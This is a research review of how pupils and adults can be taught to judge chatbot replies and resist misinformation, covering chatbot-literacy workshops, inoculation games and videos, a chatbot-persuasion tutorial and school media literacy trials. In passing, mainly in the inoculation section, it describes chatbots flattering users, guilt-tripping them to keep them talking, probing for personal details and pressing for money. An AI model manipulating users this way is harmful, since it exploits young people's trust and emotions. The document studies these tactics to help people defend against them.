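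*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* describes a two-hour workshop that the team then designed to address these weaknesses and tested on pupils aged 13 to 15 at one French school. Pupils learned how chatbots generate text and why a fluent reply can be wrong, and then discussed common faults in replies as a class. In small groups, they received a goal and a prompt and predicted whether the prompt would get a satisfactory reply. They then tried the prompt and judged the reply, so they could check their prediction at once, and improved the prompt if needed.

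Two days later, the pupils used a chatbot to solve six science problems, each with a suggested prompt. The researchers did not tell the pupils that half of the prompts left out information the chatbot needed. The pupils could use the suggested prompt or write their own. After reading the reply, they judged whether it was correct, asked further questions if they wished, and wrote an answer in their own words. Other pupils at the school did the same exercises without attending the workshop.

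Pupils who had attended lessons accepted 51.5% of the weak prompts, compared with 66.7% in the comparison group. They accepted good prompts almost as often as the comparison group did (74.4% and 79.2%). After accepting a weak prompt, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% (*d* = 0.80). They were also better at distinguishing the replies to good prompts from the replies to weak ones. Their final answers averaged 11.4 out of 20, compared with 10.3, an effect size of about 0.3.

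These results are much more encouraging than the Estonian ones, perhaps because rejecting a chatbot's suggestion does less harm when pupils know what to do instead. When pupils in the comparison group replaced a good prompt with their own, their answers scored about 4 points out of 20 lower than when they accepted one. Pupils who had attended the workshop scored no lower when they replaced a good prompt. The Estonian text also included tips for using ChatGPT, but the pupils never practised them, and the puzzles gave them no way to ask the chatbot anything.

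The evidence is weaker than it appears from the numbers, though. Which classes attended the workshop depended on the school's timetable, so the two groups may have differed in science ability or in their teachers. The groups gave similar answers to a questionnaire about AI beforehand, but this is not very reassuring because those answers did not predict how pupils used the chatbot. The researchers also analysed the pupils largely as if they had joined individually instead of in whole classes, which makes chance look like a less likely explanation than it is. Even with this analysis, the difference in scores was only just statistically significant.

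The analysis also left out many pupils. Of the 162 who started, 27 attended the workshop but missed the test, and the researchers excluded another 19 who did not finish all six exercises. That left 76 taught pupils and 40 in the comparison group. The researchers attribute the absences to timetabling at the end of the school year, in which case they may not have biased the results. But if keen pupils were more likely to turn up on both days, the taught group had an advantage unrelated to the workshop.

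It is also unclear whether the workshop made pupils better at distinguishing good prompts from weak ones. The taught group scored higher on a measure from signal detection theory (*d* = 0.27), but the difference could be due to chance. The clearest change was that taught pupils were about twice as likely to ask for more after accepting a weak prompt. This habit is useful when a reply is vague or incomplete. It would help less with an invented date, because a pupil who sees nothing missing has no reason to ask, and the workshop did not cover checking facts against other sources.

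Finally, a two-day gap is long enough to show that pupils did not merely copy what they had just seen, but it is weak evidence of what they would do the following term. The pupils also knew that the exercises were part of a study, and their answers did not count towards a grade. A pupil with an essay due the next morning has more reason to accept a chatbot's first reply.

### What practice needs

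Pupils already get plenty of practice with chatbots. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) shows why this may teach them little. In the first of its four experiments, 123 undergraduates with an average age of just under 22 answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a chatbot. The students did not know that the researchers had instructed the chatbot to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, it always argued for the right answer with some students, always for the wrong answer with others, and for the right answer half the time with the rest.

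The students learned the correct answer after each conversation. A later experiment left out this feedback, and another compared results with and without it. With feedback, people followed the chatbot 67% of the time if it had always been right and 21% of the time if it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so people were no less willing to follow a chatbot that had always misled them. Trust tended to start high and fall only when people had evidence of mistakes.

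In daily life, pupils seldom learn that part of a chatbot's answer was wrong unless a teacher happens to notice. A lesson can give them this feedback by having them commit to accepting or rejecting an answer and then showing them whether they were right, which a text or a disclaimer does not do.

In these experiments, feedback mostly taught people how far to trust a particular chatbot. They were not much better at recognising when it was arguing for something true, except when they had been very confident of their own answer beforehand. If a chatbot is right 90% of the time, accurate feedback will teach pupils that it is usually right. They should then accept more of its answers, which is sensible, but they may also accept most of its errors. To help pupils tell right answers from wrong ones, the feedback would have to show how they differ.

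The examples that pupils practise on matter as well. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) tested whether 234 adults would rely on an AI system more appropriately after an exercise in finding its faults. They did not, and they relied on it less overall, possibly because they had seen its weaknesses so early. An exercise in which pupils hunt for errors in a chatbot's essay may have the same result, since they already know there are errors to find. Mixing in essays with no errors would make the exercise harder and closer to real use.

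*Shaping Credibility Judgments in Human–GenAI Partnership via Weaker LLMs* (Islam, Akgun and Billah, 2026) deliberately gave university students on a data visualisation course a chatbot that was small enough to run on a laptop and made frequent mistakes. The study randomly assigned students to think each task through before consulting the chatbot, to consult it and then evaluate its output against the course materials, or to use it as they liked. Among the 42 students who completed all three surveys, those who had to think first rated the AI least credible by the end, at 5.65 on the researchers' scale, compared with 6.60 for those who used it freely. Those who had to evaluate its output rated it 6.22, which did not differ reliably from either group.

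The study by Islam and colleagues cannot show that thinking first improved students' judgement, though it may well be a good habit. The study measured how credible students said the AI was, and a lower rating could reflect either better discernment or more general suspicion. One student's comment points to suspicion. After seeing a small model make things up, the student wrote, "I can't imagine how much bigger models hallucinate". Larger models generally make fewer such mistakes, so the student seems to have drawn the wrong conclusion. Pupils who practise on an error-prone chatbot need to know that the one on their phone has a different error rate.

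In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026), researchers planted errors in chatbots that children built on the course. Another AI model graded each child's instructions to their chatbot. If the instructions were vague or inconsistent, the system rewrote the chatbot's replies to be fluent but materially wrong, with no sign of this on the screen. This method gives children convincing errors to find. But the errors stopped once a child's instructions were good enough, which could encourage children to blame bad replies on how they had asked, as many of the Shanghai pupils did. It would be safer to plant some errors that better instructions do not remove.

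Several larger projects do not show which of these approaches works better because they studied something else. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Use AI for Learning*, tested a module in 11 secondary school classrooms in which pupils practised writing prompts that an AI system graded. The pupils wrote better prompts and became more positive about learning with AI. This does not show that they accepted fewer wrong answers, and more confident pupils might accept more. *Better answers, broader thinking* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an experiment with more than 1,000 students, run by researchers at Bocconi University working with OpenAI. It combined access to ChatGPT with training in causal reasoning. Both improved the students' work, which was judged on quality and originality. The EU Policy Lab (2025) varied the chatbot instead of the teaching, for example by having it guide students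 with questions. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) tested a role-play tutorial meant to protect people from persuasion by AI.

### Support that teachers gradually withdraw

A checklist can help pupils evaluate a chatbot's answers, but they may stop evaluating once the checklist is gone. One remedy is to give full support at first and remove it gradually, so that pupils take over each step. Xiong (2026), in *Learning to evaluate generative AI advice*, registered a trial of this idea with 480 second-year students in 24 classes at three vocational colleges in Chongqing, China. The trial is much larger than the Estonian and French studies, and Xiong assigned whole classes at random.

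The checklist, called TRACE, has five steps: state the decision, review the evidence and what is uncertain, compare the alternatives, decide which criteria matter most, and then act and update. All classes followed the same course on career decisions, with four weekly 45-minute training sessions. Six classes used both a chatbot and TRACE, six only the chatbot, six only TRACE, and six neither. The TRACE prompts shrank from full instructions to a single cue by the end.

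This design can separate the effect of the checklist from the effect of using a chatbot. It also includes a kind of test that the other studies lack. After the checklist was removed, students in the two groups that had trained with the chatbot judged the same ten pieces of AI advice. Some of the advice was sound. The rest contained a factual error, overlooked a constraint, clashed with the person's values or was based on too little information. To score a point, students had to choose a suitable action, reach a suitable judgement and explain it adequately, so a student who rejected everything would fail the items with sound advice.

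The registry entry lists no results, and several weaknesses will make them harder to interpret when they appear. Xiong registered the trial on 30 August 2026, after it had finished. The answer key was written before recruitment, according to the entry, but the analysis plan was internal, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether the main outcomes changed after the data came in. The comparison on the ten items involves only 12 classes, and nobody calculated beforehand whether that would be enough to detect a difference. On the test of AI advice, 103 of the 120 students who had used only the chatbot completed the items, compared with 114 of the 120 who had also used TRACE. If the missing students were less careful than the rest, the chatbot-only group will look better than it was, and the trial will understate the checklist's effect.

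## Inoculation: warning people about manipulation before they meet it

A checklist like the one in Xiong's trial helps pupils judge advice once they have decided to examine it, but manipulation often works by keeping people from examining anything. A post may make its readers too angry to check it, and a chatbot may flatter its users or make them feel guilty for leaving. Psychologists' best-known method of preparing people for this kind of pressure is inoculation, which means showing them a weakened example of a manipulative technique, with its refutation, before they meet the real thing. Most recent trials concern false news on social media, but as with the Estonian text about ChatGPT, the question is whether people learn discernment or only general suspicion.

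### McGuire's theory

The American psychologist William McGuire developed inoculation theory in 1961. In his work with college students, he used what he called cultural truisms, beliefs that nearly everyone in a society holds and nobody disputes, such as that people should brush their teeth after every meal. McGuire expected these beliefs to be easy to overturn because the people who held them had never had to answer an objection. He compared such people to a body that has never been exposed to germs.

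Inoculation begins with a threat, a warning that somebody will try to change people's minds and may succeed. This gives them a reason to prepare. The researcher then presents a weakened argument, such as a brief claim that brushing teeth wears away the enamel, and refutes it. Finally, people may practise by writing refutations of their own. Psychologists call this active inoculation, and they call it passive if people only read or watch. When people later meet the full-strength argument, they should have both the motivation to resist it and the arguments to answer it.

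McGuire's students prepared to defend particular beliefs. Nobody can write a lesson for every false story, so many newer programmes teach techniques that false stories share, such as impersonating an expert. *Inoculating Against Fake News About COVID-19* describes this shift, along with a renewed interest in active inoculation. Lessons about techniques apply to more stories but are harder for learners to use. Someone who has read that a certain petition is bogus only has to remember it, while someone who has learned about emotional language has to decide whether a new post is using it to mislead, because true reports of wars and accidents are emotional too.

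### Games and videos

The best-known inoculation game is Bad News, which Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2019) introduced in *Fake news game confers psychological resistance against online misinformation*. Players act as fake news producers on a simulated social network. By producing false posts themselves, they learn and practise six techniques: polarisation, appeals to emotion, conspiracy theories, trolling, deflecting blame and impersonation. The examples are humorous and exaggerated, which weakens the manipulation players are exposed to.

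The first study had no control group and few test items. *Good News about Bad News* (Basol, Roozenbeek and van der Linden, 2020) addressed both problems. In it, 196 adults played either Bad News or Tetris, and rated the reliability of 18 false posts and three true ones before and after. Bad News players lowered their ratings of the false posts more than Tetris players did (*d* = 0.60), and also became more confident in their judgements. This is a large effect for a short game, but it is based only on ratings of the false posts.

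Videos reach more people than games. In *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022) tested five short videos in six randomised trials with 6,464 participants, followed by a field study with 22,632 YouTube users. The videos covered emotionally manipulative language, incoherent arguments, false dichotomies (presenting two options as if there were no others), scapegoating, and attacks on a person instead of the person's argument. According to the University of Cambridge's *Social media experiment reveals potential to 'inoculate' millions of users against misinformation*, a single viewing made people more aware of misinformation.

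*Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a 2025 consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, notes that few other field studies exist and that none measured behaviour such as sharing. One study found that inoculated people liked and shared less misinformation, but it used a simulated social network.

Nearly all the evidence in these trials comes from adults. The review *Inoculation Theory As A Design Approach To Game-Based Misinformation Interventions* cites Axelsson and colleagues (2024), who used the game Bad News in civics classes for teenagers. The trials that measured how the effects fade did not involve schoolchildren, and neither did most of those in the dispute over suspicion.

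### How quickly the effects fade

Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues' *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (2025) is the most thorough study of how inoculation fades. Its five experiments, with 11,759 participants in total, tested a text about climate science, the game Bad News, and a video about emotional language. Some participants received a short repeat lesson, called a booster, eight or nine days later.

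| Format | Effect immediately (*d*) | After 8 or 9 days | After 29 days | After 29 days, with a booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text on climate science | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Bad News | 0.78 | 0.24 (could be chance) | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Video on emotional language | 0.30 | – | 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

Each experiment measured something different, so the rows are not directly comparable. In the first, participants estimated what percentage of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. A misleading petition lowered the average estimate from 84% to 80%. Among people who read the inoculation text before the petition, the average rose from 85% to 92%. In the second experiment, participants rated the reliability of misleading posts, and in the third they had to tell manipulative posts from neutral ones.

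The text inoculated people against one claim, while the game covered six techniques. Maertens and colleagues suggest that the text's effect lasted longer because a specific claim is easier to remember and recognise. According to the paper's abstract, the videos' effects can last a month, but according to its discussion, they lost significance within two weeks. The final experiment, shown in the table, supports the abstract.

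The booster results suggest that people mostly need reminding of what they learned, not of the danger. One group watched the original video and later a second one that reviewed how to spot emotional manipulation, and the effect at 29 days was 0.44. For another group, the second video only warned them again about misinformation, and the effect was 0.26, hardly more than the 0.23 for people who had no booster. Showing the original video again did no better (0.25). Across the experiments, how well people remembered the lesson predicted their resistance to misinformation more strongly than their motivation did. This counts against part of McGuire's theory, which gives threat a central role, although motivation did seem to help people remember.

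The evidence for boosters is weaker for the other formats. With the text, the effect was larger in the group that got a booster, but the difference could be due to chance. With Bad News, even the boosted group showed no clear effect after a month, although it remembered more about the techniques.

Tests can also act as boosters. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, describe two earlier experiments by Maertens and others. In one, players took tests immediately after playing Bad News and again one, five and 13 weeks later, and they still rated false posts as less reliable at 13 weeks. In the other, players took no tests between the first day and the ninth week, by which time the effect was negligible. A school could give pupils short quizzes after a course to help its effects last. But researchers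 who test pupils every month may overestimate how long those effects would last without the tests.

### Discernment or suspicion

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed five published studies of Bad News and Go Viral!, a similar game about COVID-19, using a method that measures discernment and general suspicion separately.

Discernment improved by 0.17 among players and by 0.09 among people who had played Tetris or nothing. That difference of 0.08 could easily be due to chance. General suspicion rose by 0.57 among players and by 0.16 in the comparison groups, a difference of 0.41 that is much harder to attribute to chance. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham concluded from this analysis that the games mainly make people doubt all news more.

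They also explain why the original analyses looked better. In the first study of Bad News, the true posts were obviously true, but many of the false ones were ambiguous. Players who became more suspicious of everything would lower their ratings of ambiguous posts more than their ratings of obviously true ones, so the false posts would lose more credibility even if players had learned nothing about telling true from false.

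The test with participants closest to the age group of interest supports the critics. In *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023), four teams of psychology students in Canada repeated the experiment by Basol and colleagues with 353 undergraduates, almost all aged 18 to 25, using 24 false posts and eight true ones. After participants played Bad News, their belief fell by 0.58 for the false posts and by 0.51 for the true ones. One team found a slightly larger effect on false posts than on true ones, but discernment did not improve in the combined data. *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) likewise found no improvement when participants judged Indian headlines.

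The American Psychological Association's statement suggests that the suspicion may come from the tests themselves, if they contain more false items than true ones. Participants who notice that most posts are false have good reason to lower all their ratings. This could have happened with the Canadian students, who saw three false posts for every true one. But those who played Tetris saw the same posts and became only slightly more suspicious, so the mix of posts can explain the result only if the inoculation game made players more likely to notice that most were false.

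Other ways of warning people about misinformation can have the same side effect. Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. In the United States and Poland, most of these lowered belief in both false and true claims. In Hong Kong, the effects were not statistically significant. A follow-up in the United States found that all the effects, good and bad, had disappeared within a week. The study did not test an inoculation game or video, so although critics of inoculation sometimes cite it, it shows only that the risk is general.

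Supporters of inoculation have since replied with a much larger analysis, *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2026). It reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants, using the same family of methods as the critics, and found that both games and videos improved discernment without increasing general suspicion.

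The psychologist Tom Stafford finds this reply persuasive but not decisive. He notes in *Helping people spot misinformation* that all the data come from the research group's own studies. If those studies share a flaw, such as false posts with unrealistically clear signs of manipulation, adding more of them makes the estimate more precise without removing the flaw. The reanalysis by Modirrousta-Galian and Higham also used the group's data, but the Canadian students collected their own data.

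Two details in the supporters' own experiments make this concern more serious. First, the results can depend heavily on the choice of headlines. In *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation*, players rated one set of headlines before playing Bad News and a different set afterwards. Discernment improved significantly when set A came first, but not when set B did. Second, some experiments measured how well people told manipulative posts from neutral ones, rather than true posts from false ones. A video about emotional language should help people spot it, but a true post may contain such language and a false one may not.

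Results vary even on the narrower measure. Biddlestone, Roozenbeek and colleagues tested three videos in an experiment with 1,583 participants, reported in *Development and validation of six inoculation videos that prebunk manipulation tactics*. All three videos helped people detect manipulative content, and none detectably changed how they saw other content, but only the video on polarisation clearly improved discernment. A change in how people see other content can cancel out part of the gain even when it is too small to detect.

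Practice with feedback might help, as it could with chatbots' errors. In four experiments, researchers added feedback exercises to Bad News and a similar game, Harmony Square, and found that players became more discerning than those who played without feedback. Most of the gain came from recognising real news. However, Modirrousta-Galian, Higham and Seabrooke found no differences in discernment among Bad News, practice with feedback and a control condition.

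Schools choosing a format have better evidence for videos than for games. The evidence is also better for teaching pupils to recognise a named technique than for teaching them to judge what is true. Independent teams have repeatedly failed to find that the game Bad News improves players' ability to tell true posts from false ones, so a teacher who uses it should also give pupils plenty of true posts to judge.

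### A tutorial on persuasion by chatbots

*Train Yourself as an LLM* tested a related idea with chatbots, using a 15-minute tutorial called LLMimic. Participants play the part of a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, during its training. They choose the next word of a sentence, then imitate sample answers to questions, then pick which of two replies would earn a higher reward, and their score changes after each choice. Some of the material is about manipulation. For example, participants write persuasive messages about losing weight and learn how chatbots appeal to emotion and tailor what they say to the user. As in Bad News, people learn about persuasion by producing it, but LLMimic spends more time on how the persuader works than on refuting its arguments.

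The experiment randomly assigned 274 American adults to the tutorial or to an 11-minute video about the history of AI. Each participant then talked to one of three chatbots. One asked for a donation to Save the Children, one tried to get money for no specific cause, and one recommended hotels, prioritizing some labeled "Featured". Participants knew they would not pay real money.

| Chatbot | Persuaded after the video | Persuaded after the tutorial | Average payment after the video | Average payment after the tutorial |
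|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charity appeal | 75.9% | 69.2% | $47 | $50 |
| Request for money without a cause | 32.4% | 26.2% | $20 | $11 |
| Hotel recommendation | 60.0% | 44.7% | – | – |

*The average payments include people who paid nothing.*

Across the three chatbots, the tutorial reduced the odds of being persuaded (the number of people persuaded divided by the number not persuaded) by 42% (*p* = .045). The share of people persuaded fell less, from 59% to 48%. Part of that fall arose because more of the tutorial group happened to meet the least persuasive chatbot. Allowing for this, the difference is about nine percentage points. The result is only just statistically significant, and the true reduction in the odds could be anywhere from 1% to 66%. The effect was not significant for any single chatbot.

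The share of people persuaded fell by about as much for the honest charity appeal as for the request without a cause. If both falls are real, the tutorial made people harder to persuade in general, as the paper acknowledges. A pupil who has learned to resist every suggestion from a chatbot may ignore a good one, such as advice to tell a parent about bullying.

The payment results are more favourable. Among those who agreed to pay, the tutorial group gave more to the charity and less to the other chatbot. When people who paid nothing are included, average giving to the charity hardly changed, while the average payment to the other chatbot fell by more than 40%. This pattern is consistent with discernment, but only 11 people in each group agreed to pay the other chatbot, so a few generous or cautious individuals could have produced the difference. The money was also imaginary, which makes it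 easier to be generous.

It is unclear how the tutorial worked. Participants who took it rated their AI literacy higher (55 out of 70, compared with 51), but people with higher ratings were no harder to persuade. The tutorial did not lower trust in AI more than the video did, and it had no clear effect on whether people said they could notice or prevent AI's influence on their decisions, which is the skill the experiment was meant to build.

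LLMimic's participants talked to the chatbot in the same session as the tutorial, when they were most likely to remember what it taught. The effect of Bad News fell by more than two-thirds in nine days, and LLMimic's could fade just as fast. The sample included no minors, and only about 3% of participants were aged 18 to 24. Six to ten messages from a stranger asking for money are a poor model of a 14-year-old's conversations with a chatbot she has used every evening for months. Younger users may have less experience of sales tactics, and someone who thinks of a chatbot as a friend may not expect it to use them.

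### What inoculation could target in chatbots

The obvious tactics to warn young people about are flattery, guilt-tripping users who try to leave, and requests for personal details, because they bear on reliance, emotional reliance and disclosure. None of the trials described here targeted these tactics. LLMimic came closest, with a chatbot that sought money through appeals to relationship and scarcity, but the researchers measured whether people paid, not whether they stayed too long or revealed too much.

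McGuire's steps would transfer fairly easily. A teacher could warn pupils that some chatbots may use guilt to keep them talking, then show a mild example in which a companion chatbot says it will be lonely if the user goes. The refutation would explain that a program produced the sentence and that nobody is waiting for a reply. Pupils could then write a subtler version and practise ending a conversation that contains one, since they may recognise the tactic and still find it hard to leave.

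Judging by the results for the climate text, pupils would probably remember a lesson on one familiar line longer than a lesson on guilt in general, but it would protect them less when a chatbot used different words. Flattery is harder to teach about because people enjoy it, and a chatbot's praise for an essay may be deserved. Pupils would need examples of deserved and undeserved praise, and they would have to say what in the essay, if anything, supports it.

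Requests for personal details raise the same difficulty. A chatbot may need to know about an old knee injury to help with a running plan, but it doesn't need the name of the pupil's school. If pupils practised only on intrusive questions, they could learn to refuse relevant ones too. A trial would therefore have to measure how often they still answer relevant questions.

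## Media literacy lessons in schools

Most inoculation programmes last only minutes, and researchers have tested them mainly on adults. Schools can spend much longer on the same problem, and for decades many have taught media literacy, the ability to judge what appears in print, on screen and online. If the shorter programmes are limited by their length, media literacy lessons should have changed pupils' behaviour as well as their knowledge.

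### What the averages combine

*Media Literacy Interventions* (Jeong, Cho and Hwang, 2012) pooled 51 tests of media literacy teaching and found an average effect of *d* = 0.37. The average covers knowledge of the media, criticism of them, beliefs about how realistic and influential they are, attitudes, confidence and behaviour. A course that taught pupils how advertisers work could therefore count as a success even if it didn't change what they bought.

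*Effects of Media Literacy Intervention on Weight-Control Products Digital Marketing Targeting Adolescents* reports a trial in which adolescents had lessons about how companies market slimming products online. Afterwards they understood the marketing better, judged it more critically and felt more able to resist it. Their intention to buy the products fell slightly, but the fall could easily be due to chance (*p* = .35).

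A more recent analysis, *Media Literacy Interventions Improve Resilience to Misinformation* (Huang, Jia and Yu, 2024), combined 49 experiments with 81,155 participants and separated some of the outcomes. The effect size was 0.27 for belief in misinformation, 0.76 for discernment and 1.04 for sharing. Oddly, the largest effect was on the outcome closest to behaviour. This may be because such experiments usually ask people whether they *would* share a post, and people who have just had a lesson on false news know which answer the researchers want.

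Researchers also dispute the figure for discernment. *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* reanalysed the individual answers of 30,530 people in 30 experiments and found that media literacy training made people more likely to call any item false, but no better at telling true from false. Altay and Pfänder, in *How effective are interventions designed to help people detect misinformation?*, suggest a likely reason for such disagreements. Researchers usually calculate discernment by subtracting people's ratings of false news from their ratings of true news, which mixes ability with general suspicion.

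The early tests of the game Bad News may have overstated its benefit, because people who only become stricter about all claims can seem better at telling true ones from false ones. Suppose a pupil accepts every claim she finds convincing enough, which at first means 98% of true claims and 50% of false ones. A lesson then makes her demand more of all claims without helping her tell them apart. If convincingness follows a bell curve, she might now accept 94% of the true claims and 31% of the false ones. The gap between the two rates would grow from 48 points to 63.

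As with chatbots' answers, the extra suspicion helps less when more of the claims are true. Her share of sound decisions rises from 74% to about 82% if half the claims are true, but falls from 93% to 91% if 90% are. Most people may not need it. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined 67 articles covering 194,438 people in 40 countries, and found that people were already better at recognising false news as false than true news as true (*d* = 0.32).

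### Teaching pupils to leave the page

Teachers often have pupils judge a website by its design, its address and whether it names an author. MediaSmarts' *Can Media Literacy Backfire?* warns that this can make pupils easier to fool, because people who spread disinformation have learned to imitate the traditional signs of reliability.

In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) looked for a better method by observing 10 historians, 10 professional fact-checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates as they evaluated live websites. The historians and students often fell for features that anybody can fake. The fact-checkers soon left an unfamiliar site and opened new tabs to find out what others said about it, which researchers call lateral reading.

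The website of the International Life Sciences Institute, for example, presents the group as a nonprofit that provides science to improve health. Education Week (2023) notes that the site does not mention that Mars, the maker of M&M's, cut ties with the group because the company did not want to take part in "advocacy-led studies". A reader can find this quickly by searching for the group's name.

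Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues (2021), in *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet*, tested whether teachers could teach teenagers this routine. They ran the trial in a compulsory government course at six high schools in Lincoln, Nebraska. Over three months, 271 pupils had six lessons of about an hour each on judging online sources, while 228 had the usual lessons. The researchers assigned pupils in groups, not individually.

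The lesson plan that Wineburg and colleagues published shows how the teaching discouraged blanket distrust. The teacher first demonstrates the wrong method on the website of the Against Malaria Foundation, which pupils might reject because of its plain design, dot-com address and prominent requests for money. Pupils then search in groups and find that the foundation is a well-respected charity. Next they examine a post by a doctor with more than 280,000 followers and find that he sells disputed remedies and has received several official warnings about his claims. Pupils learn that searching can raise their trust in a source as well as lower it.

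By the end of the semester, pupils who took the lessons had doubled their scores on a test of judging online sources, a significantly larger improvement than the comparison group's. They still earned only half of the available points (Andrews, 2022, *It doesn't take long to learn how to spot misinformation online*), so they had started with about a quarter. Google's charitable arm funded the study.

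The test limits how much pupils can gain from suspicion alone. In two of its six tasks, one of the two sources was trustworthy, such as a government chart next to a graphic that named no source. The other four used sources that deserved doubt, so pupils who had only become warier could have scored higher on them. The scores also reflect what pupils can do when a teacher asks them to evaluate a source. According to Education Week, students do not read laterally unprompted, and the researchers did not measure whether the taught pupils began to do so at home.

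Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues found gains with a similar course for 2,278 middle and high school pupils (*Instruction Increases Canadian Students' Preference for and Use of Lateral Reading Strategies*). Only 316 of them were in classes with a comparison group, but the same teacher taught each of those classes and its comparison group. A better teacher therefore cannot explain the difference in results, but might in Nebraska, where only the teachers of the new lessons had been trained beforehand.

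### Short tips and a single session

Shorter teaching has a weaker record. In 2020, Guess and others tested six written tips for spotting false stories on adults in the United States and India. The tips take a few minutes to read. *Countering Misinformation Early* (Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the tips improved discernment in India by 0.11 standard deviations, the same kind of unit as *d*, but only among urban, English-speaking internet users. Guess and others found no effect when they delivered the tips face to face to other Indians.

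Badrinathan's *Educative Interventions to Combat Misinformation* tested an hour of in-person training in an experiment with 1,224 Indian adults during the 2019 elections. Trainers taught and demonstrated two tools for verifying information, but trained participants became no better at identifying misinformation overall. Voters may have had little wish to check stories that suited their party, and an hour gave them little time to practise.

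Such programmes kept spreading despite these disappointing results. *How Effective Are Media Literacy Interventions at Countering Misinformation* (Blair, Gottlieb and colleagues, 2024) reports that UNESCO alone ran 26 of them in 59 countries and regions in 2022 and 2023. Amar and colleagues slightly overstate the failures when they write that every earlier trial in the Global South had found no effect, since they also cite the gain of 0.11 in India and gains of 0.12 to 0.15 from a four-minute video in Côte d'Ivoire.

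### Four months of classes in Bihar

Amar and colleagues suspected that earlier programmes had been too short and poorly suited to their audiences, so they designed a longer course for pupils aged 13 to 18 in Bihar, India's poorest state. Between November 2023 and March 2024, the pupils attended four 90-minute classes in community libraries, with homework in between. Teachers covered the harms of misinformation, biases in people and the media, ways to judge sources and verify claims, and how to talk to relatives who spread false stories. In one role play, a pupil acting as a child responded to a parent who shared misinformation at dinner. The lessons used examples about health.

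The researchers surveyed 13,592 pupils in 583 villages who had said they were interested in a government course. They then randomly assigned about half of the villages to the media literacy course. Pupils in the other villages took four classes in conversational English, so attention and extra schooling could not explain a difference between the groups. On average, pupils attended three of the four classes. Four months after the course, the researchers telephoned a random subset of 2,059 pupils.

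| What the researchers measured | Effect soon after the course | Effect four months later |
|---|---|---|
| Telling true health claims from false ones | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Telling true political stories from false ones | – | 0.31 |
| Willingness to share true claims and not false ones | 0.21 | – |
| Trust in reliable sources over unreliable ones | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Preference for scientific medicine | 0.21 | – |
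| Awareness of misinformation and of biases | No clear effect | – |
| Choosing a newspaper, volunteering to correct rumours | No clear effect | – |

*Effects are in standard deviations of the comparison group.*

Judging a course by a knowledge test can be misleading. As the awareness row shows, pupils who had taken the course were no better than the comparison group at defining the biases their teachers had explained, yet they judged claims better. A written exam on those definitions would have led the school to conclude that the course had failed. In other courses, as the slimming-product lessons show, pupils could pass an exam without getting better at judging claims.

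The discernment results need some care because, as in the example of the pupil who becomes stricter, suspicion alone could have improved the scores. The true health claims were familiar ones, such as that smoking causes lung cancer, and nearly all pupils accepted them. Many also accepted the false claims, and 55% of the comparison group believed that exorcism can cure snake bites. Extra suspicion would therefore lower belief in the false claims much more than in the true ones. Pupils who took the course did become slightly more sceptical of true claims at first, which Amar and colleagues defend as a reasonable trade-off in a country where even well-known news outlets have broadcast doctored footage.

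The follow-up after four months was more encouraging, as the loss of belief in true health claims was no longer detectable. Pupils were also better at judging stories from the 2024 general election, although the course had avoided politics. Their belief in false political stories was 0.31 lower than in the comparison group, while their belief in true ones was almost the same. This is the trial's best evidence that pupils had learned something they could apply to new material. However, the remaining gain in judging sources came from greater distrust of unreliable ones, and trust in reliable ones may have fallen slightly.

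Parents improved too, by 0.27 on health claims, about as much as their children. They attended no classes, but the pupils brought home summary sheets and did some of the homework with their families. The researchers could reliably detect the parents' improvement only for health claims, so the parents may have learned particular facts rather than a general skill.

The evidence on behaviour is weaker. Pupils entered a lottery and chose between a subscription to a respected newspaper and one to an entertainment magazine as their prize. They could also volunteer as "truth ambassadors" to dispel rumours during a crisis. The course had no clear effect on these choices overall, though it did among boys. Most pupils in both groups gave the most favourable answers, which left little room for improvement. Those who took the course reported checking facts more often, but nobody observed them doing it.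 Amar and colleagues wanted to track whether pupils got vaccinated, but could not obtain the records.

The two groups also had different kinds of teachers. A media literacy organisation chose 50 people from 400 applicants to teach the course, including journalists and professional fact-checkers, while a local consultant recruited the English teachers. Better teaching may therefore explain part of the effect, and a school that gave the same lesson plans to its own overworked staff might see a smaller one.

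### Why some courses worked

Teaching time is the most consistent difference between the stronger and weaker results. The courses in Nebraska and Bihar both lasted five or six hours, spread over months, whereas Badrinathan's training took one hour. Jeong et al. and Huang et al. both found larger effects for programmes with more sessions. In Bihar, pupils seemed to need at least two classes to benefit at all and three to benefit on most measures. But pupils who kept coming were probably keener to begin with, and the researchers could not afford to vary the course length at random.

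Extra time does not seem to help if teachers fill it with extra topics. Jeong and colleagues found that programmes with more components had smaller effects. The Nebraska team reached a similar conclusion after a pilot with 441 pupils in another district, and cut other material to give pupils more practice in lateral reading. The Bihar course is an exception because it covered many topics and favoured general critical thinking over fixed tips. But its teachers reviewed earlier lessons in every class, so repetition may matter more than a narrow syllabus.

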